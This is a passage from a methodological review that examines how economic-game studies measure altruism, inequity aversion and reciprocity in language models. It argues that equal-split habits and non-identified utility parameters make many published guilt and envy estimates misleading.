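| One budget at a time | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| All budgets in one prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.889 |
| 21 listed options | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.916 |

Human averages in comparable studies range from 0.860 to 0.967, so in the main version every model matched or beat the best human sample. The format still affected the scores of the two small models, Llama and Qwen, but barely changed those of the two large ones. This is an improvement on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose score dropped sharply when it chose from a list. But the variations did not include the reworded prices that had lowered scores the most in 2023.

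Multiplying the hypothetical payoffs by 1,000 lowered Qwen's score to 0.935, although the relative prices were the same. Giving the models an age, a gender or an occupation did not change any model's consistency. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert personas such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP, so a persona's effect may depend on the task or the role.

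These appear to be the newest GARP scores for giving, but the models they cover were released between July 2024 and March 2025 and are well behind the current frontier. Some 2026 studies use related tasks for other purposes. Abels and colleagues, for instance, use social budget lines, among other tasks, to estimate preference weights.

### Splitting the tokens equally also passes

A model could get a perfect score while ignoring the price of giving. Suppose it always keeps 50 tokens and passes 50. In the two-budget example, it would end with $50 for itself and $25 for the other player on the first budget, and $25 and $50 on the second. Each outcome would take 125 tokens on the other budget, more than the 100 available, so the choices do not conflict. The same holds for any number of budgets.

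Always splitting the tokens in the same proportion maximizes a well-known utility function. A chooser with Cobb-Douglas preferences, U = own^a · other^(1−a), spends the share a of its tokens on its own payoff, whatever the prices. This is the CES function in the limit as r approaches zero. A researcher who fits that function to the choices of an equal splitter will find an altruism weight of 0.5 and no errors. The chooser will look like a perfectly consistent altruist, though it may only be following a rule to give away half the tokens.

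There is good reason to think language models have this habit. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight models a plain dictator game with varied system prompts, amounts and units, and most of the models typically chose an even split under every variation. DeepSeek-V3 was one of two models that hardly ever chose anything else, and it also has the highest CCEI in the main version of Wang and colleagues' test. In Wang and colleagues' plain dictator game, GPT-4o gave exactly $50 out of $100 in all 100 runs.

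Evidence from inside a model supports a similar conclusion. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which gave 46.4 percent in the plain game. The model gave 22.1 percent when told to be selfish, but only 49.1 percent when told to be generous. The researchers then looked for features, or patterns of activity in the network, that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. The features they classed as concerning fairness made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely. Pushing the model's activity in the generous direction moved its answers toward an equal split. A model with a continuously adjustable altruism weight could give 60 or 80 percent when told to be generous, so generosity for this model seems to mean an equal split.

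None of this shows what the models do when the price of giving changes. In a plain dictator game, splitting the tokens equally also splits the payoffs equally. Zhang and colleagues varied the price by multiplying whatever the model gave by 0.25 or by 4, and the push in the generous direction increased giving there too. But their budget lines meet only at the point where the dictator keeps everything, so they test consistency only weakly. The choices could violate GARP only if the model gave something at one multiplier and nothing at a higher one.

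Consistent moral choices raise a similar doubt. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) tested nearly 40 models on structured dilemmas and found at least one from each major provider whose choices were approximately consistent. But most of the fitted utility functions clustered around neutral positions, and a model that always answers near the middle will be consistent even if its answers don't depend on the details of the dilemma.

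### Does giving respond to its price?

Chen and colleagues worried that the model's choices might cluster in one place, so they checked whether each player's payoff fell as it became more expensive. For every run, they correlated the ratio of the two payoffs with the ratio of their prices. The correlation averaged −0.951 for GPT and −0.681 for people, so the model seems to have been very sensitive to price.

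This check cannot detect an equal splitter. Fifty tokens buy less of a payoff when its price rises, so an equal splitter's payoffs always move against the prices. The correlation is exactly −1, even better than GPT's. The researcher has to look at the tokens instead. Under the CES function, the share of tokens that the chooser keeps is

share kept = g / (P^s + g), with s = r/(1 − r) and g = [a/(1 − a)]^(1/(1 − r))

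where P is the price of a dollar for the chooser divided by the price of a dollar for the other player. When r is zero, s is also zero, P drops out, and the share is always a. Any other value of r means that the division of tokens changes with the price. The fitted parameters imply the following choices, shown beside two simple rules.

| Tokens kept out of 100, if a kept token is worth | GPT-3.5 Turbo (fitted) | Human subjects (fitted) | Equal tokens | Equal payoffs |
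|---|---|---|---|---|
| half as much as a passed one | 34 | 77 | 50 | 67 |
| the same | 52 | 82 | 50 | 50 |
| twice as much | 70 | 87 | 50 | 33 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was clearly not splitting the tokens equally. An equal split would put r at zero, but r averaged 0.525 across individual runs with a standard deviation of 0.047, so hardly any run can have come close to that. The model was not equalizing payoffs either, since it moved tokens toward whichever player got more for them. Under the fitted function, the other player receives nearly four times what the model keeps when passed tokens are worth twice as much. A Fehr-Schmidt chooser would never give this much, because giving more than equalizes payoffs lowers its own payoff and, if it is envious, adds a penalty for being behind.

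The objection still applies to the four newer models, because Wang and colleagues report how consistent the choices were but not how the split of tokens changed with the price. GPT-4o cannot have split the tokens exactly equally in every run, because that would have scored 1 and it scored 0.994. It could still have done so in most runs.

Chen and colleagues interpret GPT's higher r as a stronger preference for efficiency than people have. That comparison is shaky because the human subjects put an average weight of 0.735 on themselves, and *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) points out that when this weight is above about 0.6, the fitted r partly reflects self-interest.

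### A rule that does respond to price

Responding to price rules out the equal split, but other rules of thumb remain. If a and r are both 0.5, the formula above simplifies to

share kept = value of a kept token / (value of a kept token + value of a passed token)

This is a simple rule that divides the tokens in proportion to the two exchange rates. If a kept token is worth 80 cents and a passed one 20 cents, the chooser keeps 80 of 100 tokens and passes 20. GPT's fitted values of 0.512 and 0.520 put it close to this rule. Chen and colleagues also print a sample answer to a practice question with these rates, in which the model keeps 80 tokens and passes 20. The answer states that this split will maximize the model's own return, but that would require keeping all 100.

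The study's other tasks give more reason for suspicion. In them, the same model divided 100 tokens between two risky assets, between money today and money in a month, and between meat and tomatoes.

| Division of tokens between | GPT-3.5 Turbo: weight a, exponent r | Human subjects: weight a, exponent r |
|---|---|---|
| self and a stranger | 0.512, 0.520 | 0.735, 0.330 |
| meat and tomatoes | 0.501, 0.491 | 0.583, 0.386 |
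| today and next month | 0.504, 0.466 | 0.513, 0.981 |
| two risky assets | 0.508, 0.488 | 0.618, 0.335 |

(In the last row, a is the weight on the better of the two outcomes.) People's parameters depend considerably on what they are dividing, and they favor themselves over a stranger far more than they favor meat over tomatoes. GPT's parameters are nearly the same whatever it is dividing. Its altruism weight is 0.488, and its weight on tomatoes is 0.499. The simplest explanation is that GPT applied roughly the same numerical rule to every pair of items, and that the fitted altruism weight has little to do with altruism. The social estimates differ from 0.5 by several times their standard errors of 0.004, so the rule is not exact, but any specifically social effect in these choices is small.

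A defender of the utility view can reply that the rule of dividing tokens in proportion to the exchange rates maximizes a utility function, (√own + √other)², which treats the two players equally and gives less weight to each further dollar a player receives. No test on these budgets could distinguish the rule from the utility function. Their predictions differ when something changes that matters to an altruist but doesn't affect the exchange rates. If the other player starts the round with $50, a chooser with this utility function will pass fewer tokens, while one that follows the rule will divide them as before.

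The changes of format already provide a test of this kind, since they leave every payoff the same. Chen and colleagues print sample answers for one pair of exchange rates in all three formats. With the standard wording, the model passed 20 tokens out of 100. With reworded prices, it passed none. When it had to choose between payoffs of $40 and $10 (an equal split of the tokens) and payoffs of $72 and $2, it chose the first and cited fairness, although the fitted function ranks the second higher. These single answers may be unrepresentative, but the averages for the reworded prices are no better. The correlation between payoffs and prices went from −0.951 to 0.267, so the model now tended to buy more for whichever player's payoff was more expensive, like the dictator in the two-budget example.

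A habit of answering "50-50 split", which Chen and colleagues suggested as a cause, cannot explain the result in the social tasks. A model that split the tokens equally would have had a CCEI of 1 and a correlation of −1, and one that split the payoffs equally would also have satisfied GARP. With the reworded prices, GPT-3.5 Turbo did neither reliably, and the utility function fitted to its earlier choices no longer described its choices from the same budgets.

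## What the fitted inequity-aversion numbers measure

Most published guilt and envy estimates for language models come from simple games in which two players divide a fixed sum. These games provide less information than budget experiments, in which the price of giving changes from round to round. Some researchers calculate the two parameters directly from a model's average offer and lowest accepted offer in the ultimatum game, which gives a guilt parameter of about 0.5. Others fit them to dictator game offers by maximum likelihood, which gives guilt parameters between 1.5 and 3.7 for most models. Both methods have problems serious enough that the estimates don't measure what they appear to measure.

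### Point estimates from the ultimatum game

In 2024, Ross and colleagues used the direct method on models that are now several generations old. Each model played both roles, with pools of up to $10 and offers in whole dollars.

The envy parameter comes from the responder's choices. A responder who is offered s out of a pool P gets s − α(P − 2s) from accepting and zero from rejecting. At the offer where the two are equal,

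α = s / (P − 2s)

Ross and colleagues took s to be the smallest offer that the model accepted more than half the time. With a $10 pool, a smallest accepted offer of $1, $2, $3 or $4 gives an α of 0.125, 0.33, 0.75 or 2, respectively. These are upper limits, because a model that accepts $3 and rejects $2 could have any α between 0.33 and 0.75.

The formula also can't account for a model that rejects every offer, as Llama 2 13B did. Accepting $5 out of $10 leaves neither player ahead, so no amount of envy explains rejecting it. The very large α estimated for this model is a sign that the utility function doesn't describe its choices.

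For guilt, Ross and colleagues used

β = 1 − (average share offered)

A formula of this form is correct for a different task, in which a dictator chooses between keeping the whole $10 and an outcome where both players get x dollars. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 10β and the equal outcome is worth x, so the dictator is indifferent when β = 1 − x/10. A dictator who feels more guilt will accept a smaller x. Ross and colleagues cite a human study by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) for their method, and Nunnari and Pozzi note that this study used dictator games as well as ultimatum games. But in the ultimatum game, the share in the formula is what the proposer gives away, so a model that offers more gets a lower β, which implies less guilt.

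| Model | Average share offered | Guilt (β) from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |

Ross and colleagues concluded that the models had higher guilt parameters (β) than people, but this difference comes from estimating β differently for the two groups. They used this formula for the models and took their human benchmark from Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, which has an average β of 0.315. Most human proposers offer between 40 and 50 percent, so the formula would give them a β between 0.5 and 0.6, at least as high as any model's.

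Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, followed the same approach with Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. They ran each configuration 100 times at a temperature of 1 and estimated α at 0.454 and β at 0.542. The formula gives that β for an average offer of 45.8 percent, which is close to the averages of 46 to 48 percent they observed when they gave the players male or female names. They describe a larger β as a greater willingness to offer substantial amounts, but in the formula a larger β corresponds to a smaller offer.

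Their α of 0.454 is also hard to reconcile with their report that Gemma-7B accepts any positive offer. A responder with that α would reject anything below 24 percent of the pool, including $1 or $2 out of $10. One that accepts $1 out of $10 has an α of at most 0.125. The 0.454 probably comes from the smaller pools, where a dollar is a large share of the money. For example, accepting $1 out of $4 gives a point estimate of 0.5.

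Corazzini and colleagues emphasize that guilt exceeds envy in Gemma-7B, which they call an inversion of the typical human pattern. But this guilt figure would also be above 0.5 for an ordinary human proposer, so the inversion may not be evidence of anything about the model. Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis also showed that the human pattern is not firmly established.

### Fear of rejection

Even a correct formula could not recover guilt from ultimatum offers alone, because an offer also depends on what the proposer expects the responder to accept. Suppose a selfish proposer has $10 and believes the responder will accept $1 with 10 percent probability, $2 with 30 percent, $3 with 60 percent, $4 with 90 percent and $5 for certain. The expected earnings from these offers are $0.90, $2.40, $4.20, $5.40 and $5.00, so the proposer offers $4. It has no guilt, but its offer looks generous, and the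 formula above gives it a β of 0.6. If it believed the responder would accept any of these offers, it would offer $1, and the formula would give it a β of 0.9.

The responder, by contrast, moves last and knows what each answer will pay, so a rejection can't come from a mistaken guess about the other player. It can still come from a wish to punish a low offer as well as from envy, but the ultimatum game provides more evidence about α than about β.

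Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, studied both roles in six newer models without fitting a utility function. They varied the amount from $10 to $10,000, told the model whether its opponent was a person or another AI, and asked it either to play for itself or to advise a person. They collected 50 answers for each combination, each in a new conversation. As responders, the models stated the lowest share they would accept.

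| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest acceptable share | Envy (α) implied by that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

The last column applies α = s/(P − 2s) to the averages, so it is only a rough guide. By this measure, four of the six models have a lower α, or less envy, than people, who average 0.83 in strategic games. Every model also offers more than the minimum it would accept.

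Araujo and Uhlig found that most of the models' arguments for generous offers were about getting the responder to accept. When models mentioned fairness, they most often treated it as a way to make acceptance more likely. Some also argued that a large offer was the safe choice because they didn't know the other player's preferences. In one case, Mistral 7B advised a person to keep $1 and offer the other $9 to an AI, arguing that this would make a payoff above zero more likely.

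A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, as Araujo and Uhlig warn. Some of these explanations also contained basic errors, such as recommending tit-for-tat in a game that is played once. But the offers support the same conclusion. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, doubling all the payoffs doubles the utility of every outcome, so a proposer's preferred share should not depend on the size of the pool. The proposer's beliefs about rejection can depend on the size, since a responder may be less willing to turn down 20 percent of $10,000 than 20 percent of $10. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the amount grew, by 5 to 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Gemma 3 offered a larger share, and GPT-5 mini did not change. Gemma 3 is also the model that gave nothing in Cook and colleagues' dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer.

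Sensible beliefs about rejection cannot explain all of it, however. When Llama 3.3 70B played for itself against another AI with $10 at stake, it offered about 92 percent. As a responder in the same situation, it agreed to accept about 2 percent. No proposer needs to offer 92 percent to avoid rejection, and one who feels guilty about being ahead but dislikes falling behind would offer no more than half. When the same model advised a person playing against an AI, it recommended offering only 7 percent. The formula Ross and colleagues used would assign a β of 0.08 to the 92 percent offer and 0.93 to the 7 percent offer.

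Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers gave up compared with the best they could have done. They assumed a person would accept 25 percent and an AI would accept whatever the same model had named as its own minimum. All the models fell short, but Araujo and Uhlig counted an offer that was too low as a total loss, so the shortfall does not measure generosity. The DeepSeek model lost everything when it advised a person playing against an AI. With $10 at stake, it recommended offering about 10 percent, although as a responder in that situation it wanted about 27 percent.

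### Maximum likelihood on dictator offers

Cook and colleagues used their dictator game, in which a refusal leaves the dictator with the whole pot, so the dictator has no reason to fear rejection. They fitted parameters for guilt, envy and noise to the offers of nine open-weight models. They report the estimates as logarithms and swap the usual letters for guilt and envy. The table converts the logarithms back and restores the usual letters.

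| Model | Guilt (β) | Envy (α) | Noise (λ, as a share of the pot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |

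Eight of the nine guilt parameters are above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. Mistral Small 3.1, a typical case, has a β of 1.53. Keeping $8 and giving $2 then has a utility of 8 − 1.53 × 6, or about −1.2, so the model should prefer that both players get nothing. For OLMo 2, even keeping $6 and giving $4 would be worse than both getting nothing. Cook and colleagues did not offer the models a choice like this, and the dictator offers are no evidence that any of them would choose nothing for both players.

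To see where such large numbers come from, let p be the share of the pot that the dictator offers. Up to an equal split, the utility of the offer is

(1 − β) + (2β − 1) · p

When the share offered, p, is more than half, the giver's utility is (1 + α) − (1 + 2α) · p, which falls as p rises for any α above −0.5. Together with the slope for offers below half, this produces the opening section's prediction that the giver offers nothing if β is below 0.5 and half if β is above it. A giver that makes no mistakes therefore offers half whether β is 0.6 or 6, so we can't tell those values apart from its offers.

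The softmax rule adds noise, so the fit can also use offers that miss the peak. With options a tenth of the pot apart, an offer of 50 percent is exp(0.1 · (2β − 1)/λ) times as likely as one of 40 percent and exp(0.1 · (1 + 2α)/λ) times as likely as one of 60 percent. Each ratio is the same for every step on its side of 50 percent. All the predicted probabilities therefore depend on two quantities, (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, but the fit has to estimate three parameters, α, β and λ.

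Two quantities can't determine three parameters. For Mistral Small 3.1, the values in each row below predict exactly the same offers, apart from rounding.

| Guilt (β) | Envy (α) | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 1.53 (reported) | 2.09 (reported) | 0.29 (reported) |
| 3.00 | 5.80 | 0.71 |

Under all three rows of parameters, the model offers half of the pot 46 percent of the time, 40 percent of the pot 23 percent of the time, and nothing about 1 percent of the time. The first row's envy parameter equals the human average for individual choices, and its guilt parameter is within Fehr and Schmidt's limit. The third row describes a model so averse to inequality that it would destroy large sums to avoid it. Because all three rows predict the same dictator offers, we could not find out which is right by collecting more of them.

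Offers that cluster around half show that β is well above 0.5 relative to the noise. A high β with a lot of noise and a moderate β with little noise produce the same cluster. The reported β values exceed 1 because the reported λ values are around 0.3, nearly a third of the pot. If the computer followed the equations that Cook and colleagues print, the data could not have determined λ. All nine values lie between 0.25 and 0.38, and this similarity may reflect where the computer's search began.

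The standard errors are small, at 0.034 for the logarithm of Mistral Small 3.1's guilt parameter. Cook and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on random resamples of the data. If every fit starts its search from the same parameter values, the fits can all stop near the same answer and produce small standard errors, even when many other answers fit equally well. Dictator offers alone also can't show that λ is small, though Cook and colleagues take its small fitted value as a sign that the Fehr-Schmidt function explains the offers well.

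### Envy, and models that never vary

Envy (α) is even harder to estimate from these offers, because the dictator rarely ends up with less than the other player. The only evidence about α is how often the model gives away more than half by mistake. With λ fixed, fewer such offers mean a higher α. If there are none, the estimate grows without limit, and the data can't distinguish extreme envy from a complete lack of such mistakes.

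OLMo 2 offered slightly more than half on average. Its estimates imply that 37 percent of its offers exceed half, and under a utility function with positive envy (α), each of these offers counts as an error. A negative α could also explain them, since a β of 0.90, an α of −0.30 and a λ of 0.05 predict the same offers as the reported values. A negative α would mean that OLMo 2's utility rises with the other player's payoff even when that player is ahead. Cook and colleagues could not have found a negative α, because they estimated its logarithm and negative numbers have no logarithm.

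The sign of α distinguishes dislike of inequality from general concern for the other player. When the chooser is ahead, β could reflect either, because it is also the Charness-Rabin weight on the other player's payoff. The two explanations differ only when the chooser is behind, and a dictator game provides almost no evidence about that case.

Gemma 3 offered zero every time, so every β below 0.5 fits its offers equally well, as with the perfectly consistent chooser in the opening section. Cook and colleagues infer that the model's aversion to inequality is quite low. But the average human β in individual choices is 0.37, and an error-free dictator with that value would also give nothing. Similarly, GPT-4o gave exactly half in all 100 of Wang and colleagues' dictator games, so every β above 0.5 fits its choices equally well.

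Gemma 3's explanation also shows that a dictator game doesn't completely remove beliefs about rejection. In one answer, it wrote "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing," which is the standard argument for a low offer in the ultimatum game. Gemma 3, like Phi 4 when it appealed to commonly accepted offers, seems to have confused the two games. Gemma 3's zero may therefore be no better evidence of a considered preference than Phi 4's 40 percent.

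For comparison, Cook and colleagues included what they call the pie game, in which one player divides the pot into two shares and the other chooses which share to take. A selfish player should divide the pot equally, since the opponent will take the larger share. All eight models in this test did so, or came close. Gemma 3 can therefore move from zero to half when the rules reward it. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 offered close to half in both games, so they may answer half to any question about dividing a pot.

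Cook and colleagues treat offers that stay the same share of the pot as it grows as evidence of consistent preferences, but a model that always answers "half" or always answers "zero" would also pass this test.

### Which prompts the estimates describe

Cook and colleagues presented the basic game in three ways. In the first prompt, a pot is to be divided "between us". The second describes Player A and Player B and assigns the model the role of Player A. The third asks the model to advise Player A, who wants as many points as possible. Cook and colleagues do not state which of these prompts they used for the utility estimates.

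When maximum likelihood works properly with this choice rule, the average predicted offer equals the average offer in the data. The parameters for Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average offer of 43 percent. In Cook and colleagues' regression, this model offered about 47 percent when told that it was Player A, 19 percent in the "between us" version and 4 percent as an adviser. Pooling the three equally would give an average of 23 percent, far below the 43 percent that the parameters imply.

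The same calculation for the other Mistral models, OLMo 2 and the three Phi models gives averages within about four percentage points of their offers as Player A. The two Llama 4 models fit this pattern less well, and Maverick's estimates match its offers in the "between us" version. Most of the parameters therefore seem to describe behavior under one prompt, in which the model plays a named role.

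Leaving out the adviser prompt makes sense, since a model that follows its instructions will recommend keeping everything. Leaving out the "between us" version would matter more. A model that offered every amount from zero to half equally often would give 25 percent on average. Mistral Small 3.1 gave less than that in this version, so its fitted β would have been below 0.5. Whether the model's β falls above or below 0.5 therefore depends on the prompt, a problem that the section on rewording takes up.

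The Llama 4 results also show that fitting a single set of parameters can obscure a mixture of two kinds of offer. Cook and colleagues describe these models as alternating between offers near zero and offers near half. But Maverick's fitted function implies that 64 percent of its offers lie strictly between the two, because a softmax rule with a straight-line utility can't produce two separate peaks. If Maverick does alternate, its β of 0.17 describes neither kind of offer.

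### The comparison with people

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model except Maverick (and Gemma 3, which they could not fit) dislikes inequality notably more than people do. The human figures they attribute to Nunnari and Pozzi are unreliable, as the opening section explained. Correcting their human guilt value from 0.42 to 0.37, the value for individual choices, makes the apparent gap slightly larger.

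The more serious mismatch is in the values the estimates can take. People's estimates come from many kinds of task, including some that let the chooser fall behind or change the total payoff. In the December meta-analysis, 57 of the 145 human envy estimates were zero or negative, as were 21 of the 144 guilt estimates. The logarithmic form ruled out such values for the models. Any of the eight high guilt estimates could also be replaced by a value below 1 without changing any predicted offer, so the size of the parameters doesn't support the claim that models exceed people.

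A better way to compare the models with people is by whether β is above or below 0.5. This can be inferred from the dictator offers, because moving toward an equal split raises the dictator's utility if β is above 0.5 and lowers it if β is below. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40 percent of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have a β of 0.25 or zero. Eight of Cook and colleagues' ten models are above 0.5, counting Gemma 3 as below. Under the prompts used for the fit, equal sharing was therefore more common among these models than the standard human distribution would predict.

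### Equality or a larger total

The Charness-Rabin allocation choices can set equality against a larger total, which is impossible when dividing a fixed sum. Horton and colleagues gave these choices to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model, 100 times each at a temperature of 1. The table shows the option that fits each motive in four of the choices.

| Options (chooser's payoff, other's payoff) | For equality | For the larger total | For own payoff | People choosing the first option |
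|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 400, 400 or 375, 750 | First | Second | First | 52% |
| B: 600, 300 or 500, 700 | Second | Second | First | 67% |
| C: 800, 0 or 400, 400 | Second | Tie | First | 78% |
| D: 200, 800 or 0, 0 | Second | First | First | 100% |

Choice C is a dictator game with only two options, so it can separate a selfish chooser from an egalitarian one but provides no evidence about concern for the total payoff. Choice A sets equality against the total. A Fehr-Schmidt chooser would take the second option there only if its α were below about −0.07, because that option gives it less money and puts it behind the other player.

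When not told what to care about, Llama 3 70B appeared mostly selfish, while the other three models leaned toward the larger total. GPT-4o divides the money equally in a plain dictator game, but it tended to favor the larger total over equality when the two conflicted. Its equal divisions are therefore poor evidence that it dislikes unequal outcomes. They may show concern for the other player, or a habit of splitting fixed sums in half.

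For each of four models, Horton and colleagues also calculated which mixture of versions instructed to be fair, efficient or selfish would best reproduce the human choices. The fair version received no weight for three of the models and 10 percent for GPT-4o. Self-interest and concern for the total payoff could therefore approximate most of the human choices.

Choice D would be a good test of Cook and colleagues' estimates. Taking 200 while the other player gets 800 is worth 200 − 600α, so a chooser with an α above one third should prefer that both get nothing. The α values fitted to all nine models are well above this, from 1.10 to 3.30. No human subject chose to destroy the money. Even when Horton and colleagues told models to care only about fairness, DeepSeek and Llama 3 70B did not choose the equal outcome of zero. Mistral Small 3.1 probably would not choose it regularly without such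 an instruction. If it took the 200, that would be strong evidence against the reported α of 2.09 and for the equivalent set of parameters with an α of 0.24.

### What the estimates establish

The ultimatum studies show what models offer and what they accept. Most of the models accept smaller shares than people do, a finding that doesn't depend on knowing what the responder expected. The guilt figures contain no information beyond the average offers researchers used to calculate them.

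The dictator estimates are somewhat more informative if we don't interpret β and α separately. They show which offer a model favors under a given prompt and how strongly. According to the fitted parameters, OLMo 2 offers half about 5.5 times as often as it offers 40 percent, while Mistral Small 3.1 offers half about twice as often. These ratios don't change when β, α and λ move together, so they are a sound basis for comparing models that received the same prompt.

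Pure self-interest also fails to describe what most of these models write in the dictator game. A selfish chooser with any amount of noise would offer 40 percent more often than half, and zero most often. Eight of the nine fitted models do the reverse. A β above 1 implies that a model would pay more than a dollar to remove a dollar of inequality, but researchers would have to offer the models that trade to find out whether they would take it.

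## Separating reciprocity from altruism and from expectations

The Fehr-Schmidt function has no term for how the other player has behaved. If a researcher fits it to a game in which one player responds to another, such as a trust game or prisoner's dilemma, a returned favor appears as guilt and revenge appears as envy. In these games, a generous second player may be reciprocating or may care only about payoffs, and a generous first player may be acting out of kindness or may simply expect to make money.

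### Returned favors without reciprocity

Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, had 96 students in Zurich play a game in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees this before choosing. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got 5 and the defector got 50. Each student said what they would do as first mover, and as second mover after each possible first move.

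About 38 percent of them were conditional cooperators, who as second movers cooperated after cooperation and defected after defection. A concern for payoffs can explain this pattern without reciprocity. After cooperation, the second mover chooses between 30 points each and an outcome of 50 for themselves and 5 for the other player. Defecting is worth 50 − 45β, where β is the guilt parameter, so anyone with β above 4/9 cooperates. After defection, the choice is between 10 points each and an outcome of 5 for themselves and 50 for the other player. Anyone who dislikes being behind, or is indifferent to it, takes the 10. Trust games have the same problem, because a second player who receives the tripled money is usually well ahead, and returning some of it narrows the gap.

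To isolate reciprocity, a researcher can offer the same two outcomes when nobody has made an earlier move. Suppose a player puts a weight of 0.4 on the other player's payoff, as in the Charness-Rabin function. That function only lowers the weight after bad behavior, but this example also raises it by 0.1 after kind treatment. The noise parameter λ is 5.

| Situation | Weight on the other player | Value of taking 50 and leaving 5 | Probability of choosing 30 each |
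|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier move | 0.4 | 32 | 40% |
| The other player has just cooperated | 0.5 | 27.5 | 62% |

The outcome of 30 each is worth 30 whatever the weight. Concern for payoffs explains the 40 percent, and reciprocity adds the other 22 points. A researcher with only the second row would estimate a weight of 0.5 and call it altruism. A researcher with both percentages could recover the 0.1 by also varying the payoffs to estimate λ. The opening section described the same kind of comparison by Charness and Rabin for unkind treatment.

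Language models complicate this test because many choose equal outcomes even without any prior kindness. If the starting weight were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the same increase of 0.1 would raise the probability of choosing 30 each only from 96 to 98 percent. The model would seem to have almost no reciprocity because the probability had little room to rise. Removing the earlier move also changes the prompt, which can itself affect a model's answer. A better control would keep the move but say that a computer made it at random.

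### GPT in a sequential prisoner's dilemma

In *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, play a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The model cooperated more than people do and overestimated how much people cooperate. Bauer and colleagues also found that a utility function for fairness and efficiency, which explains most people's choices in similar games, fitted the model's choices.

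The project began with two earlier models. Bauer's *GPT cooperates more than humans, finds research* describes how the researchers asked GPT to estimate the chance that a human would cooperate after each of its possible first moves, and to explain its choices and expectations. SAFE, the research institute that published the working paper, gives the main results in *Artificial intelligence GPT behaves more cooperatively than humans in decision-making situations*.

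| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after cooperation | 65% | 93% | 47% |
| Cooperated after defection | 69.5% | 68.5% | 16% |
| Consistent with pure self-interest | at most 0.5% | at most 2.5% | 26% |

GPT-3.5 cooperated slightly more often after defection than after cooperation, so its average choices show no sign of reciprocity. GPT-4's cooperation rate differed by 24.5 percentage points between the two cases, compared with 31 for people. These differences reflect payoffs as well as reciprocity, because the second mover chooses between different payoffs after cooperation than after defection.

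The fairness-and-efficiency model is the Charness-Rabin function without its penalty for misbehavior. Its weights on the other player's payoff, ρ when the chooser is ahead and σ when behind, cannot be negative. With the payoffs in Miettinen and colleagues' experiment, cooperating after the other player cooperates requires a ρ of at least 4/9, and cooperating after the other player defects requires a σ of at least 1/9. The human rates in the table match those from that experiment. If GPT faced the same payoffs, we can convert the cooperation rates into limits on ρ and σ.

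| Share of choices that imply | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ of at least 0.44 (when ahead) | 65% | 93% | 47% |
| σ of at least 0.11 (when behind) | 69.5% | 68.5% | 16% |

Miettinen and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all their subjects and got a ρ of 0.44 and a σ of zero. GPT-4 differs most from people when it is behind. In about two thirds of cases, it gave up 5 of its 10 points so that a player who had just defected would get 50. Neither a Fehr-Schmidt player with any envy nor someone who wanted to punish the defection would do this.

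In *Decoding GPT's hidden 'rationality' of cooperation*, Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023) concluded from this fit that GPT "hyper-rationally" tries to maximize social welfare while also striving for self-preservation. They inferred self-preservation because GPT put more weight on its own payoff than on the human's. But most people in these games do the same, and nothing in the game threatens the model's survival. The 2025 version makes the more modest claim that GPT can reflect the preferences behind human behavior even when its choices differ from people's.

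The function accounts for 84 percent of GPT-3.5's observations and 97 percent of GPT-4's, but this is weak evidence for it. Every combination of second moves is compatible with some permitted values of ρ and σ, so only first moves, together with the player's beliefs, can contradict the function. With a ρ of 0.9 and a σ of 0.2, cooperating is better than defecting in every position, whatever the player expects. Even a program that always printed "cooperate" would fit perfectly, and GPT-4 cooperated most of the time. Miettinen and colleagues warn about permissive models for this reason. The same function fitted 82 percent of their human subjects, and would have fitted 95 percent without the limits on its parameters.

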